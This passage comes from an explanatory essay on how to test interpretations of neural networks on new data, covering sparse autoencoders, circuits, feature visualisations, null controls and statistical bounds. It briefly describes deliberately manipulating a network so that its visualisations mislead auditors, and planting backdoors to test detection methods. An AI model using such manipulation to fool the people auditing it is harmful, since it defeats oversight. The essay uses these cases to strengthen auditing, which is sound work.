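With two dimensions and r = 1, the two limits are equal. Suppose the average squared activation is 9 along the main direction and 1 across it. The best single direction loses 1 of the total 10, or 10%. If the dictionary's direction is 30 degrees off, Δ² is 0.5 and the extra loss is ((9 − 1)/2) × 0.5 = 2, which raises the loss to 30%.

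The researchers' remedy, called GAE, first rotates the dictionary towards the new directions, then adjusts it to reproduce the new activations. It needs about 2,000 unlabelled activations from the new data and takes less than three seconds on the two main models. The same features are active on each input as before, but their directions change.

The table shows results for transcoders, a relative of sparse autoencoders. Each score is a normalised measure of how much the model's output falls when the 32 most important features are removed, so a higher score means the features in the explanation matter more to the output.

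| Model and new text | Original dictionary | Best alternative that requires training | GAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, later web pages | 1.017 | 1.476 | 1.494 |
| GPT-2 Small, financial filings | 1.025 | 1.542 | 1.618 |
| GPT-2 Small, misleading prompts | 0.737 | 0.921 | 0.963 |
| Pythia-1.4B, later web pages | 1.091 | 1.315 | 1.354 |
| Pythia-1.4B, financial filings | 0.828 | 1.297 | 1.652 |
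| Pythia-1.4B, misleading prompts | 1.021 | 1.530 | 1.693 |

These scores show that adapting the dictionary helps, but the comparison has no scores for familiar text, so we can't tell how much the shift had harmed the dictionary. On Llama-3.1-8B the improvement was much smaller, from 0.789 to 0.794.

The geometry also explains only part of the problem. On the misleading prompts, rotation alone reduced GPT-2's gap from 7.63 to 0, but the score fell from 0.74 to 0.44. Using both steps left a gap of 1.59 but raised the score to 0.96. The theorem limits how much of the activations the dictionary misses, but it doesn't cover how well the dictionary's features explain the model's behaviour.

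In one example, the researchers took the three most important features for a prompt that GPT-2 should complete with "American" and calculated how strongly they favoured nationalities over unrelated words. The total was −0.55 with the original dictionary, meaning that the features favoured the unrelated words, and +1.39 with the adapted one, although the features and their activations were the same. The adapted features may not keep their old meanings, however, so a label written for the original dictionary would need checking again.

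### Circuits in image classifiers

The closest evidence on image classifiers concerns circuits, which are the parts of a network that together produce a particular behaviour. *Certified Circuits* (2026) describes finding the circuit for a class using ImageNet photographs, then again using shifted photographs of the same class. The overlap between the two circuits is the number of components they share divided by the number in at least one of them.

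A method that leaves out unstable components generally gave higher and more consistent overlap between circuits than standard methods did. The exception was ImageNet-O, a collection of anomalous images, where the overlap varied widely whichever method was used. The circuit that describes a classifier on ordinary photographs may therefore only partly match the one that describes it on other images.

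Some differences in measured faithfulness between datasets are just noise. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) estimates that a circuit's measured faithfulness varies by a median of 5.6 percentage points when only the test sample changes. A drop smaller than this on new data would be weak evidence that the explanation had failed. *Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (2026) distinguishes two ways a shift might do harm, by changing the circuit for one class or by making the circuits for different classes too similar.

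### Forecasting which rule a model follows

All of these studies start with an explanation and check it on new data. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to forecast a model's behaviour on new data from how it processes familiar data. They trained 270 small transformers to label strings of round brackets as true or false. Two rules fitted the training data equally well. Under the counting rule, a string is true if it has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets. Under the nesting rule, the brackets must also be in a valid order.

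| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Starts with an opening bracket | In the training data? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (()) | True | True | Yes | Yes |
| (() | False | False | Yes | Yes |
| )(( | False | False | No | Yes |
|)( | True | False | Yes | No |
| ))(( | True | False | No | No |

The models had one to three layers and differed in number of heads, random starting point, order of training data and weight decay, a setting that discourages large parameters. All reached at least 99% accuracy on familiar strings. On unseen strings, 66 followed the counting rule perfectly, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and many of the others fell in between.

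The researchers looked at where each head attends at the end of a familiar string. They call a position a violation if more closing than opening brackets have appeared by that point. They call a head hierarchical if its attention cleanly separates violations from other positions in at least 80% of the familiar strings that contain both. They guessed that a model with such a head would follow the nesting rule.

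A model counted as following the nesting rule if it did so on more than half of the unseen strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head followed the rule. Of the models that followed the rule, 68% had such a head, so the absence of a head was much less informative than its presence.

Li and colleagues also checked the forecasts on models they had not used to fit the predictors. The table gives the AUC for random groups of held-out models, then for models with new combinations of depth and weight decay.

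| Basis for the forecast | Held-out models | Models with new settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical heads | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General statistics of attention | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

Knowing the settings was more useful than looking inside the model when the settings were familiar, but almost useless when they were new. The attention patterns were still informative under new settings.

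A second experiment used 79 language models that turn statements into questions. For "My dog who doesn't sing does dance", one rule moves the first auxiliary verb to the front and gives "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?" The correct rule moves the main auxiliary and gives "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?" The two rules gave the same answers on the training data. The presence of an attention head that attended to the main auxiliary predicted which models followed the correct rule with 76% precision and identified 85% of them. These figures imply that about 53 of the 79 models followed the correct rule, so predicting it for every model would have been right 67% of the time, and predictions based on the attention head were not much better.

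### Predictive value and causal faithfulness

A pattern inside a model can predict its behaviour without producing it. The two properties require different comparisons:

predictive value = P(rule | pattern) − P(rule | no pattern), across many models

causal effect = use of the rule with the pattern − use of the rule without it, in the same model

To measure the heads' causal effect, Li and colleagues made every head spread its attention evenly over all the positions available to it. Models with heads that always attended to violations on unseen strings then followed the nesting rule less often, so those heads seem to have supported the rule. Models with "sign-matching" heads, which attend to violations only if the string ends in one, followed the rule more often after the change. Those heads had been suppressing the rule, even though their presence was associated with following it.

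The researchers identified the suppressing heads from their behaviour on unseen strings. When they instead sorted heads by behaviour on familiar strings, as the forecast requires, removing the attention patterns of either type tended to reduce use of the nesting rule. A quarter of the sign-matching heads switched to consistently favouring violations on unseen strings, which may help explain the difference. The heads used for forecasting therefore did not all suppress the rule they predicted. In the question experiment, removing the predictive pattern had almost no effect.

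Intervening on familiar data would also have been a poor guide to behaviour on unseen data. Spreading the attention evenly lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average but often had a large effect on unseen ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Li and colleagues suggest that a model may have backup mechanisms that work on familiar data but not elsewhere. They also cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues in which causal features predicted errors on new data better than non-causal ones, so causal evidence can still help with forecasting.

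Some mechanisms may have no visible effect on familiar data. Of the 30 one-layer models trained without weight decay, 18 labelled unseen strings by a rule the researchers had not listed, answering true if the first bracket was an opening one and false otherwise. This rule would be right on only about 75% of familiar strings, yet these models were at least 99% accurate on them. The researchers suspect that the rule comes from a circuit left over from early in training, and that the finished model suppresses this circuit on familiar strings but not on unseen ones. They could identify the rule only from the models' answers to unseen strings.

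The forecasts depended on conditions that an auditor of a single image classifier would not normally have. Li and colleagues could compare hundreds of models and check which patterns went with which behaviour. They also knew which two rules to expect and had designed the unseen strings to distinguish between those rules, so they knew that attention to violations might be informative. Even then, their list of rules was incomplete. A comparable test of feature visualisations would need many dumbbell classifiers, some with arms in their visualisations and some without, and would have to measure each one's accuracy on photographs of dumbbells on a rack.

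## How should an interpretation be tested before it is trusted on new data?

An auditor usually has one classifier, not hundreds, and has to test an interpretation on that classifier alone. Researchers have proposed various tests, which fit together into a procedure:

1. Write the interpretation as a prediction about inputs that nobody has yet run through the classifier.
2. Test the prediction on held-out data.
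3. Repeat the test on several datasets.
4. Build shifted data in which the supposed feature and its rival cues come apart.
5. Apply the same method to null cases, such as random inputs and untrained networks, where there is nothing to find.
6. Check that the method finds faults that someone has planted.
7. Measure the classifier's accuracy on shifted data directly.

Steps 1 to 4 test the interpretation, steps 5 and 6 test the method behind it, and step 7 tests the classifier.

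### Writing the interpretation as a prediction

*Inceptionism* concluded from its visualisation that the network had failed to extract the essence of a dumbbell. It is hard to think of an observation that would prove this wrong. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* mainly recommends turning such intuitions into specific hypotheses that an experiment could refute. The paper credits Lipton, and Doshi-Velez and Kim, with earlier calls for rigour, and strengthens a sample hypothesis in four stages. The right-hand column applies the same stages to the dumbbell claim.

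| Strength | Hypothesis about neurons that respond to one feature | Hypothesis about the dumbbell classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | They are the foundation of the network's function. | Arms are part of the network's idea of a dumbbell. |
| Weak | If they matter, the network should contain some. | If arms matter, the visualisation should show one. |
| Average | If the network needs them, removing them should lower its accuracy. | If the classifier relies on arms, erasing them should lower the probability of "dumbbell". |
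| Strong | Removing neurons that respond to curves should lower accuracy on round objects, and more so for neurons that respond more strongly. If the network relies on combinations of neurons instead, removing those should do more harm. | Erasing the arm should lower the probability more than erasing an equally large piece of background. If the classifier relies on the metal weights instead, erasing those should lower it more. |

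The picture of dumbbells with arms confirms only the weak version. The strong version includes a rival explanation and a result that would favour it. Setting a threshold in advance, such as a fall of at least 0.2, would improve the strong version further, because otherwise almost any fall could count as a success.

*Towards falsifiable interpretability research* also advises that "skepticism should be proportional to the feeling of intuitiveness". This fits the 2023 experiment, in which, when people relied on visualisations, their confident answers were rarely more accurate than their hesitant ones. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) likewise treat every description of a network's parts as a hypothesis, and regret that researchers have so often presented hypotheses as conclusions.

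Researchers can still look at visualisations to get ideas. Geirhos and colleagues recommend them for exploration but not for confirmation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues for statistical testing of interpretations but exempts exploratory work.

An experiment by Geirhos and colleagues illustrates why repeating a visualisation can't confirm an interpretation of it. They altered one layer of a ResNet-50 so that all 512 of its units had nearly identical visualisations. They did this by adding a term to each unit that is zero for photographs but dominates at the much higher activations reached in the search for a visualisation. The network's accuracy on ImageNet did not change. Further searches would have produced the same picture, but anyone who used it to predict the units' activations on photographs would soon have found that the predictions were wrong.

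Most auditors will never encounter deliberate sabotage like this. Geirhos and colleagues still conclude that a third party that did not train the model cannot rely on visualisations to audit it. They recommend always looking at dataset examples as well, but warn that these can be manipulated too.

### What a held-out test can guarantee

An interpretation should be tested on images other than the ones that suggested it, because a pattern that appears in nine photographs by chance will still be there when someone looks at the same nine again. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), the researchers divided their text into three parts, using 60% to train sparse autoencoders, 20% to label the features and 20% to test the labels.

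Even a perfect result on held-out data has a limit, which follows from a short calculation. Let P be the distribution of the held-out images, and Q the distribution of the images that the classifier will receive in use. Suppose the interpretation predicts the classifier's answer for every image, and let D be the set of images for which the prediction is wrong. Its share of the held-out distribution is e = P(D). The total variation distance between P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they assign to the same set of images:

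TV(P, Q) = max |P(S) − Q(S)|, over all sets of images S

D is one of these sets, so its probability under Q can't exceed its probability under P by more than this distance:

Q(D) ≤ e + TV(P, Q)

Suppose an auditor checks 300 random held-out images and finds no disagreements. If the true disagreement rate were e, the probability of this result would be (1 − e)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when e is about 1%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that e is at most about 1%.

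Suppose that a fifth of the images in use are of a kind absent from P, such as dumbbells on a rack, and the rest come from P. The total variation distance is 0.2, so the guarantee weakens to 1% + 20% = 21%. Checking 30,000 held-out images instead of 300 would improve it only to about 20%, because none of them would show a rack.

The bound can be exact, for example when we apply the interpretation "this unit detects cows" to unit B, which mostly detects grass.

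| Dataset | Distance from training data | Bound on disagreement | Actual disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 0% | 5% | 5% |
| Grass independent of label | 45% | 50% | 50% |
| Grass reversed | 95% | 100% | 100% |

The bound is often too pessimistic because it allows for the interpretation failing on every unfamiliar image. The distance is also hard to estimate for photographs, and harmless changes can make it large. If every new photograph had a faint watermark that no held-out photograph had, the distance would be 1 and the bound would be useless, even if the classifier ignored the watermark.

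A better way to strengthen the guarantee is to collect some of the missing images. If the auditor also checked 300 photographs of dumbbells on racks and again found no disagreements, the bound for the mixture would fall from 21% to about 1.2%, still with 95% confidence.

This is one reason for the third step, which is to test on several datasets, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommended, and to keep each dataset's results separate.

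An interpretation may also fail to carry over to another version of the same network. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what a science of AI would require, cites a study of language models by Tigges and colleagues. In that study, the broad mechanisms stayed consistent across training stages and model sizes, but the individual neurons involved changed considerably. A company that retrains its dumbbell classifier therefore shouldn't assume that the channel it labelled "arm" still responds to arms.

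### Separating a feature from its rivals

Ordinary datasets contain few of the images that can distinguish between competing interpretations. In the cow example, "detects cows" and "detects grass" lead to different predictions only for images of cows without grass or grass without cows. These make up 5% of the training data, so a random sample of 300 held-out images would include about 15 of them. A dataset built to test the interpretations could contain only such images.

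Biderman and colleagues propose testing an interpretation under controlled shifts that preserve the proposed mechanism and break competing shortcuts. They argue that if the mechanism is real, the interpretation should still predict the model's behaviour. For the dumbbell classifier, this means testing it on photographs of dumbbells without arms, and of arms holding something else, such as a bottle.

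They support the proposal with other researchers' experiments. Besides the BERT study, they cite McCoy and colleagues (2019), who tested models trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The models did well on familiar data but relied on shortcuts based on sentence structure that failed in a controlled test. They also cite Chrysostomou and Aletras (2022), who found that common measures of an explanation's faithfulness can mislead on data from a new domain.

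These are good reasons not to rely on familiar data alone, but they don't show how often an interpretation that passes one controlled shift also passes others. The bracket experiments by Li and colleagues come closest to measuring whether interpretations predict behaviour on new data, but they involved very small models and two known rules.

It is important to test an internal part both by switching it off and by switching it on. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example in which two internal parts, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is on if either part is on. When the input is on, switching off A changes nothing, because B keeps the output on. Someone who ran only this test might conclude that A has no role. But when the input is off, switching on A turns on the output.

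The same could happen with photographs. If either an arm or a gym background is enough for a classifier to choose the label "dumbbell", erasing the arm from a gym photograph will not change the label, but adding an arm to a kitchen photograph may.

Editing a photograph may itself affect the classifier's output. For example, a grey patch where an arm used to be is unlike anything in the training data. An auditor can control for this by making a similar edit elsewhere in the photograph, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped random patches of X-rays as well as the markers. New photographs of dumbbells on racks avoid the problem, but they may also differ from the old ones in lighting and camera.

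### Null cases

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs. The analysis tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some passed by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that methods for interpreting networks often make comparable errors, and that researchers can expose them by applying the same method to networks with random parameters. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* describes an earlier case, in which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reset all of a classifier's parameters to random values and found that many kinds of heat map stayed nearly the same. Some also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that does not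 use the classifier at all.

The statistical test is simple. Choose a score for the interpretation, such as how accurately it predicts activations. Calculate the score for the trained network, then repeat the whole analysis on B random networks with the same design. The p-value is

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high) / (B + 1)

With 20 random networks, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or 4.8%, which is just enough for the usual 5% threshold.

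*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this test to probes that predict the sentiment of film reviews from BERT's activations. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 20 random networks. Probes can do well on random networks because words such as "awful" are already in the input, and enough of this information survives random layers for a probe to use it. Without the comparison, many researchers would have taken the results from the trained network as evidence that BERT had learned to represent sentiment.

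The result doesn't prove that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. With only 20 random networks, a layer had to beat all of them to be significant, since a single tie would raise p to 9.5%. BERT's advantage over the random networks also grew in the later layers.

In another experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained representation of each word but randomised the layers above it 100 times. The word representations alone explained about 45% of the variation in location, and the output of the random layers explained about 38%. The trained network's final layers did clearly better than the random ones, so here the test confirmed that the layers had learned something about geography.

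#### Untrained networks and visualisations

An untrained network can also produce a recognisable visualisation. *Face detection in untrained deep neural networks* (Baek, Song and colleagues, 2021) examined AlexNet, an early image classifier, with random weights. In one layer, an average of 250 of the 43,264 units responded more strongly to faces than to other images (p < 0.001). Chance alone would produce at most about 43.

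Baek and colleagues then synthesised these units' preferred images in two ways. One method summed patterns of light and dark blobs, weighted by how strongly each excited the unit. The other used a generator trained on ImageNet. Both produced face-like images, so the generator can't be the only cause of the resemblance. They had selected these units for responding to faces, but auditors often select units the same way. A face-like visualisation is therefore not enough to show that a network learned about faces during training.

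Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026), in *Category selectivity observed in the human brain is distinct from category selectivity*, dispute the finding about untrained networks. They used a much stricter threshold (p of about 7 × 10⁻¹²) and checked the selected units on a second set of images. Trained networks reliably developed units that responded to faces, bodies or scenes, but none of 20 untrained networks met the criterion. With a looser threshold, some units qualified, but their preferences did not consistently hold on the new images.

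Baek and colleagues had reported that their units responded to several new sets of faces, so the disagreement is about more than thresholds. Either way, telling trained units from untrained ones required measurements on real images, because the face-like pictures did not distinguish them.

#### Choosing the right null

*PhysSAE* (2026), which studies networks trained to solve physical equations, compares each one with untrained networks and with networks trained on other equations. A score counts only if it is higher than 95% of the scores from these comparison networks. Shuffling the data takes less compute, but the test was too easy. Every concept passed it, because the physical quantities vary smoothly from point to point and shuffled ones do not.

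Comparing the dumbbell classifier's feature visualisation with one from an untrained network would test whether training contributed to the picture at all. Comparing it with one from a network trained on every ImageNet class except dumbbells would test whether the picture depends on training with dumbbell images.

A null can also show that a popular score has little value. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) compared fully trained sparse autoencoders with versions whose feature directions or activation patterns were constrained to random values.

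| Measure | Trained | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability of features | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probes built from a few features | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

A high score for interpretability is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the features that the network uses.

Some tests are so lenient that an uninformative description passes. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* considers simplified models of physical systems, which researchers often accept if they can predict their own future. In the paper, a model that replaces every state of the system with zero passed this test for 124 of 129 chaotic systems. It predicts its own future perfectly because it never changes. "This unit responds to texture" may be almost as uninformative, since nearly every photograph contains some texture.

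#### What passing a null test leaves open

The same paper shows why beating a null is not enough. The researchers labelled each sparse autoencoder feature with the word most overrepresented as the next word in the text when the feature was active. They accepted a label if the word was more than four times as common in that position as elsewhere. All 16 meaningless features they constructed failed this test, so the test seemed to work well.

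They then removed real features from the model one at a time and measured how much worse its predictions became:

effect = (rise in error on the labelled word − rise in error elsewhere) / standard error

A label had causal support if removing the feature worsened predictions of the labelled word and the effect was above 1.96. Among 405 strongly associated features, 45% had such support (95% interval 29% to 58%), compared with 0.5% of control features with similar activity. The labels were clearly informative, but more than half lacked support as descriptions of what the feature does. Some of those may still be correct, because removing a single feature can fail to reveal a real effect.

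An auditor also has to allow for the number of visualisations inspected. If each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 50 will look suspicious in a classifier with no faults. One remedy is to compare the highest score among all the classes in the audited network with the highest score in each null network.

These checks can take little computation. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that many null networks require no training and that some take no more computation than running the network once. Checking feature visualisations takes more, because the search has to run again for each null network.

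### Planted faults

Null cases show how often a method finds something that isn't there. Researchers can measure how often it misses a fault that is present by planting faults and checking whether the method finds them. Denain and Steinhardt used this approach, as did Casper and colleagues. Sharkey and colleagues also recommend testing methods on small networks with hand-set weights, because the correct explanation is then known.

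Korznikov and colleagues tested four leading types of sparse autoencoder on artificial data whose true features they knew. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of those features, although they reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data. If the researchers hadn't known the true features, they might have considered 71% a fair success.

Testing a method on a handful of planted faults can't establish a high detection rate. Caricatures revealed all six backdoors in Denain and Steinhardt's test, but a method that detects only 61% of similar backdoors would still find all six about 5% of the time (0.61⁶ ≈ 0.05). The result is therefore compatible with missing more than a third of them. Being 95% confident of a detection rate of at least 95% would require 59 successes in 59 attempts.

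The calculation also applies only to faults like the planted ones. An auditor worried about backgrounds should plant background cues and confirm that the altered classifier relies on them before testing the interpretation.

### Measuring accuracy directly

An interpretation can pass all these tests and still describe a very bad classifier, because a faithful interpretation is evidence of what a classifier does, not of whether its answers are right. For example, the interpretation "this unit detects grass" correctly predicts every decision cow unit B makes in all three datasets, including the one in which the unit gets every picture wrong.

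The two are related, however. Treat the interpretation as a classifier in its own right, which labels each image as it predicts the real classifier will. The accuracies of the two can differ only because of images on which they disagree, so

|accuracy of classifier − accuracy of interpretation| ≤ Q(D)

For the grass interpretation of unit B, Q(D) is zero, so the unit will be exactly as accurate as the rule "call it a cow if there is grass". Someone who knows that the new photographs come from a beach can predict failure without running the classifier. But a precise forecast requires knowing how often grass and cows go together in the new data, which usually means labelling some photographs, and it is then easier to run the classifier on those photographs than to forecast its accuracy.

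A fairly small sample is enough for a rough estimate of accuracy. If a classifier labels 90% of 300 randomly chosen new photographs correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points. The sample has to come from the place where people will use the classifier, and should include enough of each important kind of image. If suitable images are available from the start, this step doesn't need to be left until last.

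### Is interpretation then redundant?

An auditor who cares only about accuracy under a single known shift, and can measure it, has little need for interpretation. A shop that wants to know whether a classifier works on its catalogue, for example, should label some catalogue pictures and count the errors.

But nobody can test every possible shift. Suppose a photograph may or may not contain a dumbbell and each of ten cues, such as an arm, a mirror or a rubber floor. This gives 2¹¹ = 2,048 kinds of photograph, and testing 300 of each would take more than 600,000 photographs. An interpretation can help testers choose which kinds to try first. Because the dumbbell visualisation contains arms, they might start with dumbbells on a rack, just as an activation atlas led Carter and colleagues to paste part of a locomotive into a photograph of a snorkeller. Biderman and colleagues have this use in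 mind when they argue that interpretations should let researchers predict when a model will generalise, when it will fail and which interventions would change that.

The evidence that interpretations suggest useful tests is weak. Most known successes come from people who were developing or promoting the method, and they rarely report how many suggestions failed. Many of the successful tests used pasted patches or handwritten notes, which are unlike most shifts that occur in use. It is also unclear whether the researchers needed the interpretation. Someone who browsed the training photographs, or who knew that people eat noodles from woks, might have thought of the same test.

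An interpretability method should be compared fairly with other ways of achieving the same goal, on tasks that its developers did not pick to suit it, as Sharkey and colleagues argue. They report that such comparisons are uncommon and that the methods tested so far have not been consistently useful. A direct experiment would give two groups of auditors the same classifier and the same budget for labelling images. One group would also see feature visualisations, while the other would have only the training photographs and a list of the classifier's errors. The group that found more of the shifts on which the classifier fails would have done better.

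Auditors who follow an interpretation's suggestions can also miss other faults. In Zech and colleagues' study, an auditor who followed the heat maps and tested only X-rays without the metal token could have missed most of the problem. It would be sensible to spend part of the labelling budget on a random sample of images from where the classifier will be used, including images that no visualisation gave a reason to check.
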